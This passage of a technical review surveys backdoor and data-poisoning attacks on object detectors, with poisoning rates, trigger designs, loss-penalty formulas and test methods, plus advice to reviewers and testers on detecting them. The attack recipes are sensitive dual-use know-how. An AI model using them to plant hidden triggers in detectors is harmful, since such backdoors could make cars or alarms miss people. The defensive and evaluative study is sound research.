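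An attacker may also change only the images or only the labels because they lack access to the other. Someone who posts photos on the web for others to collect has no say in how they are annotated, so they would need a clean-label attack, which changes only the images. A hired annotator usually can't alter the photos, so they would need a clean-image attack, which changes only the labels.

### Teaching the detector that the trigger means background

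*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes a clean-label attack on object detectors. The attacker can alter some of the training images but none of the annotation files, and knows nothing about how the victim will train the detector.

To make objects disappear from the detector's output, the attacker pastes a patch at random places in the background, where it touches no annotated object. The annotations remain correct because the patch is not an object the detector should find. In YOLO detectors, the training target for a box's confidence is the probability that it contains an object multiplied by its IoU with that object. This target is zero for a background box, so the network learns to assign low confidence to boxes containing the patch. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage learns not to propose regions containing the patch. If the attacker later puts the patch on a person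 or a car, the detector treats that region as background. The patch can hide objects of any class because training does not tie it to a particular one.

In an object-generation attack, the attacker pastes the patch onto the centre of correctly annotated objects of one class. The detector learns the patch as a feature of that class and later reports an object of that class wherever the patch appears on empty background.

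Cheng and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO, using an opaque 30 × 30 pixel patch of random noise as the trigger. For the disappearance attack, they put five patches in each image. For the generation attack, they chose hair dryers, which are so rare that altering every one changed only 0.16% of the images, or about 190 of 118,000.

| Detector | Images altered for disappearance | Objects that disappeared | Objects that disappeared with a clean detector | Successful generation (0.16% of images altered) |
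|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The disappearance attack reached that level on YOLOv3, with a success rate of 92.6% at 5% poisoning and 43.9% at 1%. For DETR and Faster R-CNN, the researchers altered every training image, so an attacker would have to supply the whole dataset. Even then, DETR still detected about half of the objects.

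The disappearance test was also limited to large objects. It counted only objects that the detector found without the trigger and that were at least 150 pixels wide and high, five times the patch's width and height. This size limit ensures that the patch did not make objects disappear simply by covering them. When *BadDet+* repeated the attack with triggers scaled to the object, it measured success rates of only 32% to 38% on COCO.

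Fainter or fewer patches worked well on YOLOv3. The disappearance attack succeeded in 99.3% of cases with one patch per image instead of five, and in 98.7% with half-transparent patches. But these tests altered all the training images, so they don't show that a single faint patch would work if only 5% of the images were altered. The evidence for the generation attack is better, because the attacker alters only images of the rare class anyway. That attack succeeded in 95.3% of cases with a half-transparent patch and in 86.0% with an opaque patch of 10 × 10 pixels.

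The backdoored detectors' mAP on clean images was at most 0.9 points lower than that of clean detectors. For the generation attack, however, such a small drop doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy on one class. The attacker put a patch on every hair dryer in the training set, so the detector may have become worse at recognising hair dryers without one. Even if it missed all of those, its mAP over COCO's 80 classes would fall by at most 1.25 points.

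### Background patches in SSD training

The disappearance attack would probably be weaker on SSD MobileNetV1 than on YOLOv3. In the YOLO loss that Cheng and colleagues quote, every box that is not responsible for an object contributes, including those over the patches. SSD's hard negative mining uses only the hardest of these boxes. Early in training, the network may mistake a patch for an object, and mining will then select the boxes over it. Once those boxes score no higher than boxes over an ordinary wall, mining replaces them with harder ones, such as boxes that half overlap a real object. By then the network has learned to ignore the patch on a wall, but it has had little training that would make the patch outweigh the features of a person.

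A generation attack avoids this problem because the patch lies on correctly annotated objects, whose matched boxes always count towards the training loss. Random cropping also does little harm, because any crop that keeps an object's annotation contains the object's centre, where the patch is. The generation attack in *BadDet* had to add a small fake box that matched a single default box, whereas a real hair dryer photographed from close up can match several. This reasoning follows from SSD's training rules, and no published experiment has tested it.

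Neither version changes an object's class. Changing the class is harder with correct labels, because the attacker can't pair the trigger with a wrong class. Parsons and Li managed it for detectors that work on LiDAR, the laser scans used by self-driving cars. They used a substitute detector to optimise a small cluster of points until the cluster strongly pushed that detector towards predicting "car", then added it to correctly labelled cars in the training data. When they later added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, the PointPillars detector classified them as cars in 73% of cases, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. They added the points digitally and left open whether a physical object would have the same effect.

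### Using an ordinary scene as the trigger

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, consider an annotator who can change labels but not photos. The trigger must therefore already be in the photos, so they use a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds the images that contain all three and deletes "traffic light" from their labels. Other images with traffic lights keep the correct labels, so the network learns to leave out the traffic light only when a person and a car are also present. To make the network report an object that isn't there, the attacker adds a false label such as "truck" to the same images. To change an object's class, the attacker replaces "car" with "truck".

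The poisoning rate depends on how often the objects occur together, so the attacker can't choose it freely. Chen and colleagues therefore search the labels for a combination that is frequent enough to learn but not so frequent that the changes attract attention. In a test of combinations of two to six classes, with 280 altered images each, the attack succeeded less often as the combination grew. Their explanation is that many images contain only some of the classes and keep their correct labels, which counteracts the backdoor.

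They tested multi-label classifiers, which list the classes in an image without drawing boxes. On COCO, they falsified the labels of 1.5% of the images. In photos of all three objects where a clean classifier had recognised the traffic light, the two backdoored classifiers missed it 89.1% and 96.1% of the time. The 98% in the paper's abstract is the highest value reached at any point during training. Most users would keep the version with the best mAP, which gives the lower figures.

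Cheng, Shen and colleagues extended the attack to object detectors in *ODSCAN*. They used synthetic images from the TrojAI programme and a random pair of objects as the trigger for each model. In their illustration, a traffic light next to a sign becomes a "bus". The attack changed an object's class in 93.8% of cases on SSD and 99.1% on Faster R-CNN, and made a false object appear in 90.5% and 99.7% of cases, respectively. SSD's average mAP was 84.9% without a backdoor, and 84.7% and 85.4% with the two backdoors.

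These results are the most relevant in this section to SSD MobileNetV1 because they come from its closest relative, SSD300. But the synthetic images are much easier than COCO, where SSD MobileNetV1 reaches an mAP of about 20%. The experiment also did not include disappearance, the main attack on the classifiers.

Distance also limits this attack, as it does the global attack in *BadDet*. If SSD MobileNetV1 detects a small traffic light using only its finest feature map, a person more than about 110 pixels from the light, horizontally or vertically in the resized image, can't affect the result. A model that classifies the whole image has no such limit.

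The attacker also has little control over when the backdoor acts. People, cars and traffic lights appear together at any busy junction, so the detector will fail there even if the attacker does nothing, including during the buyer's tests. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also changes only training labels, but it lets the attacker activate the backdoor by slightly modifying the image at test time. That method targets image classifiers.

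### Hiding the trigger until the image shrinks

*TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack in which the annotations are correct for the photo a reviewer sees but wrong for the smaller version the network trains on. The attack exploits the automatic resizing of images before training. When a program shrinks an image to a fifth of its width and height by simple linear interpolation, it computes each new pixel from at most four of the 25 original pixels it replaces. An attacker who changes only those pixels can control the small image almost completely while leaving most of the large one unchanged.

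The attacker starts with a photo of someone wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. An editing tool erases this person and fills in the background, but leaves everyone and everything else in place. The attacker enlarges the edited scene, S, and looks for the smallest change Δ that turns it into the original photo T when it shrinks:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to max |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε

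Here ε is the largest error allowed in any pixel of the small image. The reviewer sees a street with, for example, a bicycle and one person, both correctly annotated. The small image used for training also contains a second person, in a bear T-shirt, who has no annotation, so the network learns to treat the wearer as background. This has the same effect on training as deleting the annotation, as in the previous section. To change the wearer's class instead, the attacker puts a correctly annotated dining table in the image the reviewer sees, at the position the wearer occupies in the small image.

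The attacks need an edited copy of the same scene. When the researchers hid the photo in an unrelated one, the annotations no longer matched anything in the small image. The misclassification attack then failed almost completely, and the disappearance attack also made the detector miss bystanders and bicycles.

In a combined VOC dataset of 14,041 images, poisoning 20 images (0.14%) hid the wearer from YOLOv4 in about 90% of cases in tests on real videos. Success depended heavily on which images were poisoned, and two randomly chosen sets of 20 gave rates of 59% and 94%. The better set had more people facing the camera, so that the bear was visible, and a more even spread of scenes.

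The researchers also trained a second detector on each poisoned set:

| Poisoned images | Success on the first detector | Success on the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14%, at 416 × 416 pixels | YOLOv4: 91.6% | YOLOv3: 86.4% |
| 0.14%, at 512 × 512 pixels | YOLOv4: 95.2% | CenterNet: 36.1% |
| 0.2%, at 512 × 512 pixels | CenterNet: 83.6% | YOLOv4: 99.0% |
| 0.5%, at 512 × 512 pixels | CenterNet: 98.3% | YOLOv4: 98.2% |

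*TransCAB* presents this as transfer between detectors, but the hidden image depends only on the input size and the resizing method, which were the same for both detectors in each pair. The results mainly show that CenterNet needs more poisoned images than YOLOv4. An attacker who does not know the victim's detector can compensate by adding a few dozen more poisoned images.

Changing the wearer's class was harder on single-shot detectors. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on Faster R-CNN, but on CenterNet it stayed below 80% even with 0.5% of the images poisoned. The paper attributes this to single-shot detectors training on far more background boxes than object boxes. A mislabelled person counts as one of the few objects, whereas an unannotated person is treated as part of the much more common background.

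The attacker has to know the detector's input size. YOLOv4 has three common sizes, so the attacker must prepare three sets, or about 60 images. The standard SSD MobileNetV1 has only one, 300 × 300, so the attacker needs only one set. But Liu and colleagues' training procedure for SSD cuts random crops from most photos before resizing them. A crop changes the ratio by which the image shrinks, so the resizing program reads different pixels and the hidden person does not appear properly. The attack would then depend on the images that training leaves uncropped. *TransCAB* also used random scaling in training, but presumably after the first resize, since the paper reports that the attack fails when photos are first resized to a random intermediate size.

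### What a reviewer can find and what the attacker gives up

| Attack | What the dataset shows | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the background | The same patch in many images, with correct annotations | Needs about 5% of images for YOLOv3, and was tested on DETR and Faster R-CNN only with all images altered |
| Patches on objects of one class | The same patch on object after object, with correct annotations | Can only invent objects, and the chosen class must be rare to keep the poisoning rate low |
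| Combination of objects | Unaltered photos with one kind of labelling error | The dataset fixes the poisoning rate, and everyday scenes set off the backdoor |
| Scene hidden by resizing | Correct annotations at full size, but an unannotated or mislabelled person at the network's input size | Must know the input size and resizing method, and cropping or an extra resize can destroy the hidden image |

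A reviewer who only compares photos with their annotations will catch the combination attack but may miss the other three. Chen and colleagues argue that their false labels look like ordinary mistakes, which is fair for a single image, but across the dataset the labels form a pattern. If the attacker deletes "traffic light" from every image that also shows a person and a car, the dataset will have many images annotated with any two of these classes but none with all three. Counting which classes occur together would reveal the gap. The attacker could hide it by leaving some of the images correctly labelled, but that would weaken the backdoor.

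Sampling by class also works for finding patches on a rare class. A reviewer looking at a page of 20 hair dryers would see the same square of noise 20 times.

Viewing the images after resizing them with the same code and settings as in training can reveal the hidden scenes. The dimensions of the original files can also be a clue. *TransCAB* found that the hidden person was hard to see when the photo was five times as wide and high as the network's input, and faintly visible at three times. For an input of 416 pixels, a photo five times as wide and high would be 2,080 × 2,080 pixels, which would stand out among VOC photos about 500 pixels wide but not among phone pictures.

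## Measuring whether a backdoor works

The success rates in the last two sections are hard to compare because each group of researchers chose its own triggers, test images and definition of success. In *BadDet+*, published in January 2026, Kealan Dunnett and colleagues repeated several of the attacks under one set of rules and found many of them weaker than the original papers had reported. These rules are useful for judging a claim about a backdoor or testing a patch suspected of being a trigger, but they don't help a buyer who doesn't know what the trigger looks like, because every step after the first involves putting the trigger into images.

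### The test, step by step

The tester first runs the suspect detector and an unpoisoned baseline on the same clean images and compares their mAP. The baseline should have the same architecture, training data and settings, since even clean copies of SSD MobileNetV1 differ by four points. The tester should also compare average precision for each class, because a large loss in one class may barely change mAP.

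The tester then makes triggered copies of the test images. Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on only one object in each copy, so a photo with twelve suitable objects becomes twelve test images. If all twelve objects carried the trigger at once, the tester could not tell whether an object vanished because of its own trigger or another object's. The extra images add little computing time for a small detector. With 5,000 photos and seven objects in each, SSD MobileNetV1 would process 35,000 images, which takes minutes on a graphics card.

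The tester then counts successes object by object. For a disappearance attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer reports under their own class. For misclassification, it is the share that the detector reports as the attacker's target class. A predicted box counts as a detection of the object if its IoU with the object's true box is at least 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues found that the choice of threshold made little difference to their attack's results up to an IoU of 0.8.

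The confidence threshold can matter much more. Chan and colleagues counted only boxes above 0.5, whereas the definitions in *BadDet+* set no confidence threshold. A successful disappearance attack can leave a low-confidence box over the object, so a tester who accepts any box above 0.1 could record some successes as failures. It is sensible to test at the threshold the finished system will use.

Finally, the tester needs controls. The first runs the triggered images through a clean detector to check that the patch isn't hiding objects simply by covering them. The clean detector should miss very few objects (under 5% in Chan and colleagues' tests). The second runs the backdoored detector on images without the trigger. *CIS-BA* (2025), which uses a spatial relation between two objects as its trigger, defines the false trigger rate as the share of these frames in which the attack's effect still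 occurs. For a patch trigger, a tester could also paste in a plain grey square of the same size and check whether it also triggers the attack.

Even with the same images and thresholds, the published definitions give different results. Suppose a backdoored detector finds 160 of 200 objects when the trigger is absent and 80 of the same 200 when it is present.

| Definition of a disappearance | Calculation | ASR |
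|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: detections lost, as a share of all objects | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues: detections lost, as a share of objects found without the trigger | 80 / 160 | 50% |
| *BadDet+*, read literally: all objects not detected, as a share of all objects | 120 / 200 | 60% |

Dunnett and colleagues may not have applied their definition literally. In one test, a Faster R-CNN with a clean mAP of about 50% missed none of the triggered traffic signs. That would be surprising unless they accepted low-confidence boxes or left out signs that the detector misses even without a trigger.

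### Objects with two labels

A backdoored detector can report one object under two classes. Non-maximum suppression normally removes overlapping boxes only if they have the same class, so a "person" box and a "bicycle" box over the same bicycle both survive. In SSD MobileNetV1, which scores each class with a separate sigmoid, a single default box can produce both. This is a full success under the attack success rate (ASR). Dunnett and colleagues therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their original class.

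Suppose a tester puts the trigger on 200 bicycles. The detector reports 198 of them as people but still reports 150 of the 200 as bicycles, so the ASR is 99% and the TDR is 75%. Only 50 bicycles have lost their original label, and up to two of those may not have been reported as people, so the backdoor has replaced the label of 48 to 50 bicycles. In general, the share of objects whose label is replaced is at least ASR − TDR and at most the smaller of ASR and 1 − TDR.

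The numbers in this example are close to those Dunnett and colleagues measured on FCOS, a single-shot detector, when they repeated *BadDet*'s regional misclassification attack on COCO. They also tested Faster R-CNN and DINO, a transformer-based detector. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Detector | ASR | TDR | Objects whose class was replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | about 24% |
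| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | about 55% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | about 41% |

The effect of a double label depends on the software that uses the detections. A car that brakes for every stop sign will still brake if the detector reports both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. A program that keeps only the most confident box at each location may discard the correct one. TDR does not show which label has the higher confidence, so a tester should record both confidence scores.

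Chan and colleagues had checked less directly whether objects kept their original labels. They scored Faster R-CNN's detections on triggered COCO images against the true annotations, and the mAP was 5.3%, compared with 36.1% on clean images. False "person" boxes do not lower the scores of other classes, so this drop suggests that most objects lost their original label.

The two groups ran slightly different attacks, which may explain the conflict. Dunnett and colleagues altered only one object per image instead of every object that was not a person, so at the same poisoning rate their detectors were trained on far fewer false labels. Their trigger was also smaller. It measured a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, while the trigger in *BadDet* was always 29 pixels. They therefore measured the 76% TDR on FCOS with a weaker version of the attack, and the original might leave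 fewer double labels.

Dunnett and colleagues also excluded objects less than 40 pixels across on their shorter side, which were too small for a four-pixel trigger. This probably explains much of the difference between their ASR of 99% on COCO and the 63% that Chan and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN.

### Why a fall in mAP does not prove disappearance

Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by mAP alone. To compute the average precision of a class, the evaluation program ranks all predicted boxes of that class by confidence and matches each annotated object to at most one of them. Each unmatched box counts as a false alarm, and the false alarms ranked highest lower the average precision most.

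Suppose a detector gives each of 100 dogs a correct box with a confidence of 0.6 and a phantom box nearby with a confidence of 0.9. The 100 phantoms rank first, so half of the boxes are wrong when the count reaches the last correct one. The average precision is 50%, although the detector has found every dog. With three phantoms per dog, it would be 25%.

Misplaced boxes have a similar effect. COCO's mAP is an average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. If every box has an IoU of 0.62 with its dog, it counts as correct at three of them, and a detector with no other faults scores 30%.

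Dunnett and colleagues found both duplicate and phantom boxes when they repeated Luo and colleagues' attack, and they suspect that the zero-size boxes in the training data cause them. Their measurements on COCO show how little the mAP on triggered images reveals about disappearance:

| Detector trained with zero-size boxes | mAP on triggered images | Triggered objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
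| FCOS | 4.9% | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 44.4% |
| DINO | 0.2% | 97.9% |

FCOS still detected more than 70% of the objects, although its mAP of below 5% suggests that it missed nearly all of them. Part of this gap may come from the test images, since Luo and colleagues put the trigger on every object at once in the mAP test but on only one object in the ASR test.

Slightly misplaced boxes probably explain only a little of the damage that Luo and colleagues originally reported. For Faster R-CNN, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which tolerates a poor fit, fell by 65%, from 57.5% to 20.1%, while mAP over all ten thresholds fell by 71%. Most of the drop must come from duplicates, phantoms, badly misplaced boxes and real disappearances, which mAP can't separate.

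Researchers still use mAP in this way. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) kept only backdoored models with an mAP above 60% on clean images and below 5% on triggered ones, both at an IoU of 0.5. These thresholds don't measure how many objects disappeared in the disappearance models. They also exclude weak backdoors from the test, so a good detection rate on these models would be little evidence that the method can detect a backdoor that hides one object in three.

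### The disappearance attacks, tested again

Dunnett and colleagues tested four ways of planting a disappearance backdoor on COCO by altering only the training data. One comes from Luo and colleagues and another from Cheng and colleagues. The other two are attempts to repair these methods. One deletes the annotation instead of setting its size to zero, and the other varies the size of the patches in the background.

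| Change to the training data | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes | 28.7% | 44.4% | 97.9% |
| Deleted boxes | 35.1% | 39.7% | 97.4% |
| Background patches of one size | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Background patches of random sizes | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |

The values are attack success rates (ASRs). Dunnett and colleagues report the mAP of clean detectors but not how many triggered objects those detectors miss, so it is unclear how much of an ASR such as 28.7% is due to the backdoor.

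Some of these backdoors would also be easy to notice because they reduce clean accuracy. Zero-size boxes reduced the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN from 37.0% to 20.4%. On DINO, the two attacks that hid over 97% of objects lowered clean mAP by 9 and 12 points. FCOS lost only two to four points under the four attacks, so a modest backdoor in FCOS is harder to spot this way than a strong one in DINO.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude from these and similar results that a disappearance attack needs control of the training. Their own attack, which uses a training penalty, made 97% of objects disappear on FCOS. But their conclusion is too broad, because in their own tests deleting boxes worked on DINO without such a penalty. An attacker may also settle for a lower success rate. A detector that misses a third of the people who wear a certain sticker is unsafe, even if no single wearer can rely on being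 missed. Dunnett and colleagues did not re-test generation attacks because, as they acknowledge, the existing methods already work well.

### Trigger size, position and poisoning rate

Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with patches of one fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues did the same on FCOS, 56.0% of objects disappeared, but only 33.4% did when they scaled the test trigger to the object. After they trained with patches of random sizes, 53.1% disappeared with the fixed-size trigger and 55.2% with the scaled one. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the drop by varying the patch size in training, and a low attack success rate at one trigger size does not show that a model is safe at another.

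*DETOUR* reports a more detailed test on DETR, using a global misclassification backdoor trained with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner of the image. The ASR was 87% at that size, about 70% when the trigger was enlarged to 100 pixels, and below 10% when it was shrunk to 10. Position mattered even more. For triggers of 10 to 40 pixels, each tested at the size used in training, the ASR averaged only about 4% over 144 positions across the image. Seeing no effect from a suspected trigger in one position is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

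In *BadDet*, random placement within the object's box made almost no difference, but its triggers were larger and the attack hid only one class. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mapillary's traffic-sign dataset, training and testing with fixed positions and then with random ones. When the attack deleted boxes, random placement reduced the share of signs that disappeared from 59.0% to 27.5% on FCOS and from 65.1% to 17.3% on YOLOv5. Random placement weakened the misclassification attack less. On FCOS, its ASR fell from 93.3% to 84.9%, although the TDR rose from 34.5% to 67.0%, so many more signs kept their original label as well.

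Raising the poisoning rate did not make the disappearance attacks effective without a loss of accuracy. On traffic signs, ASR rose with the rate but clean mAP fell, and on FCOS no rate matched the attack with the training penalty. In the misclassification attacks, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still detected some objects as both classes even at 100% poisoning, while DINO and YOLOv5 largely stopped doing so above 50%. Poisoning rates need careful comparison because they can refer to images in one attack and to objects in another. Published figures also conflict. Dunnett and colleagues give 25% as the rate in Luo and colleagues' original experiments, but Luo and colleagues' paper gives 5%.

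A tester applying these rules to SSD MobileNetV1 should set the minimum trigger size after the image is resized, because resizing shrinks the trigger. In a 640 × 480 COCO photo, the smallest trigger that Dunnett and colleagues allow, 4 × 4 pixels, becomes about 2 × 3 pixels in the network's input. The tester should also report results separately for small and large triggers.

### Are single-shot detectors easier to poison?

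In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025), Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues studied attacks in which clothing hides its wearer from the detector. They report that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resist poisoned data better than single-shot ones such as YOLO, but that an attacker who controls the training can overcome this resistance with the same small share of poisoned images. Earlier cloaking trials, from 2022, used only YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, all single-shot, so they can't show whether two-stage detectors are more resistant.

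Other experiments give a mixed answer for disappearance attacks:

| Source | Attack and dataset | Single-shot detector | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Deleted boxes, VOC | YOLOv3: 55.3% | 67.3% |
| Chan and colleagues | Deleted boxes, COCO | YOLOv3: 57.4% | 80.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Background patches, COCO | YOLOv3: 93.5% (10% of images altered) | 77.0% (all images altered) |
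| *BadDet+* | Deleted boxes, COCO | FCOS: 35.1% | 39.7% |
| *BadDet+* | Deleted boxes, traffic signs, fixed positions | FCOS: 59.0%; YOLOv5: 65.1% | 4.2% |

Cheng and colleagues' results and the traffic-sign test support the claim, but the other three rows contradict it. The two rows from *BadDet+* are the most informative because the same kind of attack on the same two architectures gives opposite rankings on different datasets, which the number of stages can't explain.

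The misclassification results don't support the claim either. Chan and colleagues' regional attack worked better on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3 on both datasets, and *TransCAB* needed more poisoned images for CenterNet than for Faster R-CNN. In *ODSCAN*, the only one of these comparisons to include an SSD, misclassification also succeeded slightly more often on Faster R-CNN. For generation attacks, Chan and colleagues' results on their two detectors differed by no more than half a point.

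Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the cause is how each detector matches boxes to objects during training. They class YOLO and DINO as detectors that match one prediction to each object, so a false label fully affects that prediction. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each object, and some of these can keep the original class. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results with fixed positions, where the TDR after misclassification poisoning was 3.1% for YOLOv5 and 5.8% for DINO, but 34.5% for FCOS and 85.7% for Faster R-CNN. It doesn't fit the COCO results, where more objects kept their original label with DINO than with Faster R-CNN.

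They also argue that disappearance is harder than misclassification because an erased object is just one of very many background boxes. This is less convincing for FCOS, whose focal loss gives easy background very little weight and so should give the erased object a larger share of the loss.

SSD MobileNetV1 matches several default boxes to one object, so if the matching argument is right, it should tend to produce double labels, as FCOS does. Its hard negative mining discards most of the background that would dilute a disappearance attack, so that attack should be diluted less. Neither prediction has been tested. The published comparisons change the backbone, the loss and the matching rule along with the number of stages. A fairer experiment would train SSD and Faster R-CNN on the same poisoned images with the same MobileNet backbone, and report the ASR, the TDR and the clean-model control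 for both. Huang and colleagues built their code base to allow such training.

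## Backdoors planted by whoever trains or distributes the model

A contractor who trains the detector has more control than someone who only poisons the dataset, because the contractor can make sure that training turns the altered images into a working backdoor. They can change the training objective, test the result with the trigger, and repeat the run until the backdoor works and the accuracy on clean images looks normal. They can also add the trigger during training, after SSD's random cropping, so that the crops don't cut any triggers off. The altered images then exist only in memory, and the dataset on disk stays clean.

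### A penalty for recognising the triggered object

The attack in *BadDet+* starts from a detector that already works and retrains it on data in which half of the images contain one object with a trigger. During this retraining, the attacker adds a penalty P to the detector's ordinary loss:

L = L_det + λ · P

P = Σ −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum covers every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object by more than a chosen IoU. For each of these boxes, z is the raw score for the object's original class, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is the score at which the penalty starts to rise steeply, and λ is the penalty's weight.

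With τ = 0, the penalty for a box is −log(1 − p), where p is the box's confidence score for the original class. For detectors with a softmax, such as Faster R-CNN, the attacker measures z relative to the scores of the other classes, which gives the same expression.

A detector with sigmoid scores already applies this function to background boxes, but the penalty applies to every box that lands on the triggered object, so it bypasses SSD's hard negative mining. It also works when the image has no other annotations.

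The same penalty works for two attacks because a detector treats "background" much like another class. Some detectors have an explicit score for it, and others treat a box as background when all its class scores are low. In both attacks, the network first has to stop giving the triggered object its original class. The ordinary loss then pushes the network towards the new class if the altered annotation gives one, or towards background if the annotation is missing, so that the detector misses the object.

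The attacker must control the images, the annotations and the code that calculates the loss. The code also needs a record of which objects carry a trigger, with their true boxes and classes, even if the altered annotations omit them. Once the detector is in use, the attacker only has to put the trigger on an object.

The penalty made disappearance attacks much more reliable on most of the detectors that Dunnett and colleagues tested:

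| Detector and dataset | Disappeared, annotations deleted only | Disappeared, with penalty | Clean mAP without backdoor | Clean mAP with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, COCO | 35.1% | 97.0% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 39.7% | 98.5% | 37.0% | 36.1% |
| DINO, COCO | 97.4% | 97.6% | 50.4% | 44.4% |
| FCOS, traffic signs | 59.0% | 93.8% | 58.5% | 56.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, traffic signs | 4.2% | 94.9% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
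| DINO, traffic signs | 94.4% | 97.8% | 59.3% | 53.2% |
| YOLOv5, traffic signs | 65.1% | 93.0% | 60.9% | 57.2% |

All of these tests used digitally pasted triggers. The traffic-sign rows cover only triggers in fixed positions, but with random positions the penalty still hid between 84% and 92% of the signs.

Separate models trained for misclassification show a similar gain. On COCO, FCOS reported 99.3% of triggered objects as the target class. Its true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects still reported under their original class, was 2.8% with the penalty and 75.9% without it. Almost no objects still received both labels, a problem that had weakened the original *BadDet* attack.

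Dunnett and colleagues also argue mathematically that the penalty should barely affect detection on clean images, assuming that the network's features for the trigger are unrelated to its features for ordinary objects. DINO lost about six points of clean mAP on both datasets, so the conclusion does not hold for every detector. A buyer with a good baseline could notice a loss of that size, but probably not the loss of about one point that FCOS and Faster R-CNN showed on COCO.

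YOLOv5 was an exception in the misclassification attack on traffic signs. Plain *BadDet* changed 96.6% of the signs to the target class and left a TDR of 3.1%, while the version with the penalty reached 92.0% and 7.5%. Dunnett and colleagues point out that YOLOv5's ordinary loss, binary cross-entropy, already penalizes any remaining confidence in the original class more than the focal loss in FCOS and DINO does. They suggest that the penalty duplicates this loss on YOLOv5 and pushes the scores to extremes. But their explanation refers to a penalty weight of 1, and they trained the YOLOv5 models with a weight of 0.001, so it does not quite fit the experiment.

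The stock SSD MobileNetV1 uses sigmoid cross-entropy, like YOLOv5, and matches several boxes to one object, like FCOS. It is therefore hard to predict whether the penalty would improve a misclassification attack on it. The penalty would more likely improve a disappearance attack, since it did so even on YOLOv5.

### Flooding the output or blanking the scene

The attacks so far mostly affect the object that carries the trigger. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains detectors to fail across the whole image when one trigger appears anywhere in it. The attacker controls the entire training process and adds the trigger to 10% of the images, but leaves every annotation correct, so someone who checks them will find no errors. The backdoor comes from a second loss, which the training program applies to the triggered images while the ordinary loss keeps the detector accurate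 on clean ones. An algorithm adjusts the balance between the two losses during training, because a fixed balance could prevent the network from learning one of the tasks.

The first form of the attack, SPONGE, floods the output with false objects. Its loss rewards the network for treating background regions as objects, giving them high class confidence and drawing small boxes. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them. (The printed formula for class confidence would lower that confidence, so its sign is probably a mistake.) The second form, BLINDING, suppresses detections. Its loss rewards the network for treating every region as background and for spreading its class predictions so evenly that no class gets a high score.

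The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard, an eighth as wide and an eighth as high as the image, at a random position. The values below are mAP on COCO:

| Detector | Training | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | No backdoor | 37.4% | 33.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | SPONGE | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | BLINDING | 36.0% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv5 | No backdoor | 35.3% | 32.6% |
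| YOLOv5 | SPONGE | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv5 | BLINDING | 34.1% | 8.5% |

As in the earlier disappearance tests, a low mAP does not show how many real objects the detectors still found. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most objects disappear under BLINDING is plausible, but the table does not include the number of objects missed.

SPONGE also slowed the detectors because NMS had far more boxes to compare. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, YOLOv5 took 114 milliseconds to process a triggered image instead of 5, which cut its speed from 196 frames per second to about 9. On a CPU, the time rose from 99 to 691 milliseconds. The delay alone could cause a failure in a car or alarm system that relies on up-to-date detections.

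SSD MobileNetV1 would probably slow down less. It has only 1,917 candidate boxes, and with lan2720's configuration nearly all of them reach NMS even on clean images. With vlschmidt's filter of 0.3, few boxes normally reach NMS, so a flood of false boxes would add more work. lan2720's file limits detections to 100, which would cap the number of false objects, but any with higher confidence than the real ones could still displace the real ones from the output.

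The architecture also limits what an attacker who controls training can do. Each cell of SSD MobileNetV1's finest feature map sees only part of the image, so BLINDING might fail to affect some small objects far from the trigger unless the attacker also changed the network's structure.

### Choosing the effect at run time

All these attackers have to decide during training what the trigger will do. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction by training a second network, a trigger generator, together with the detector. The attacker specifies which classes should disappear and which should appear, and the generator produces a matching pattern. To make the detector label people as cars, for example, the attacker selects "person" for removal and "car" for generation, and the generator adds the two resulting patterns together.

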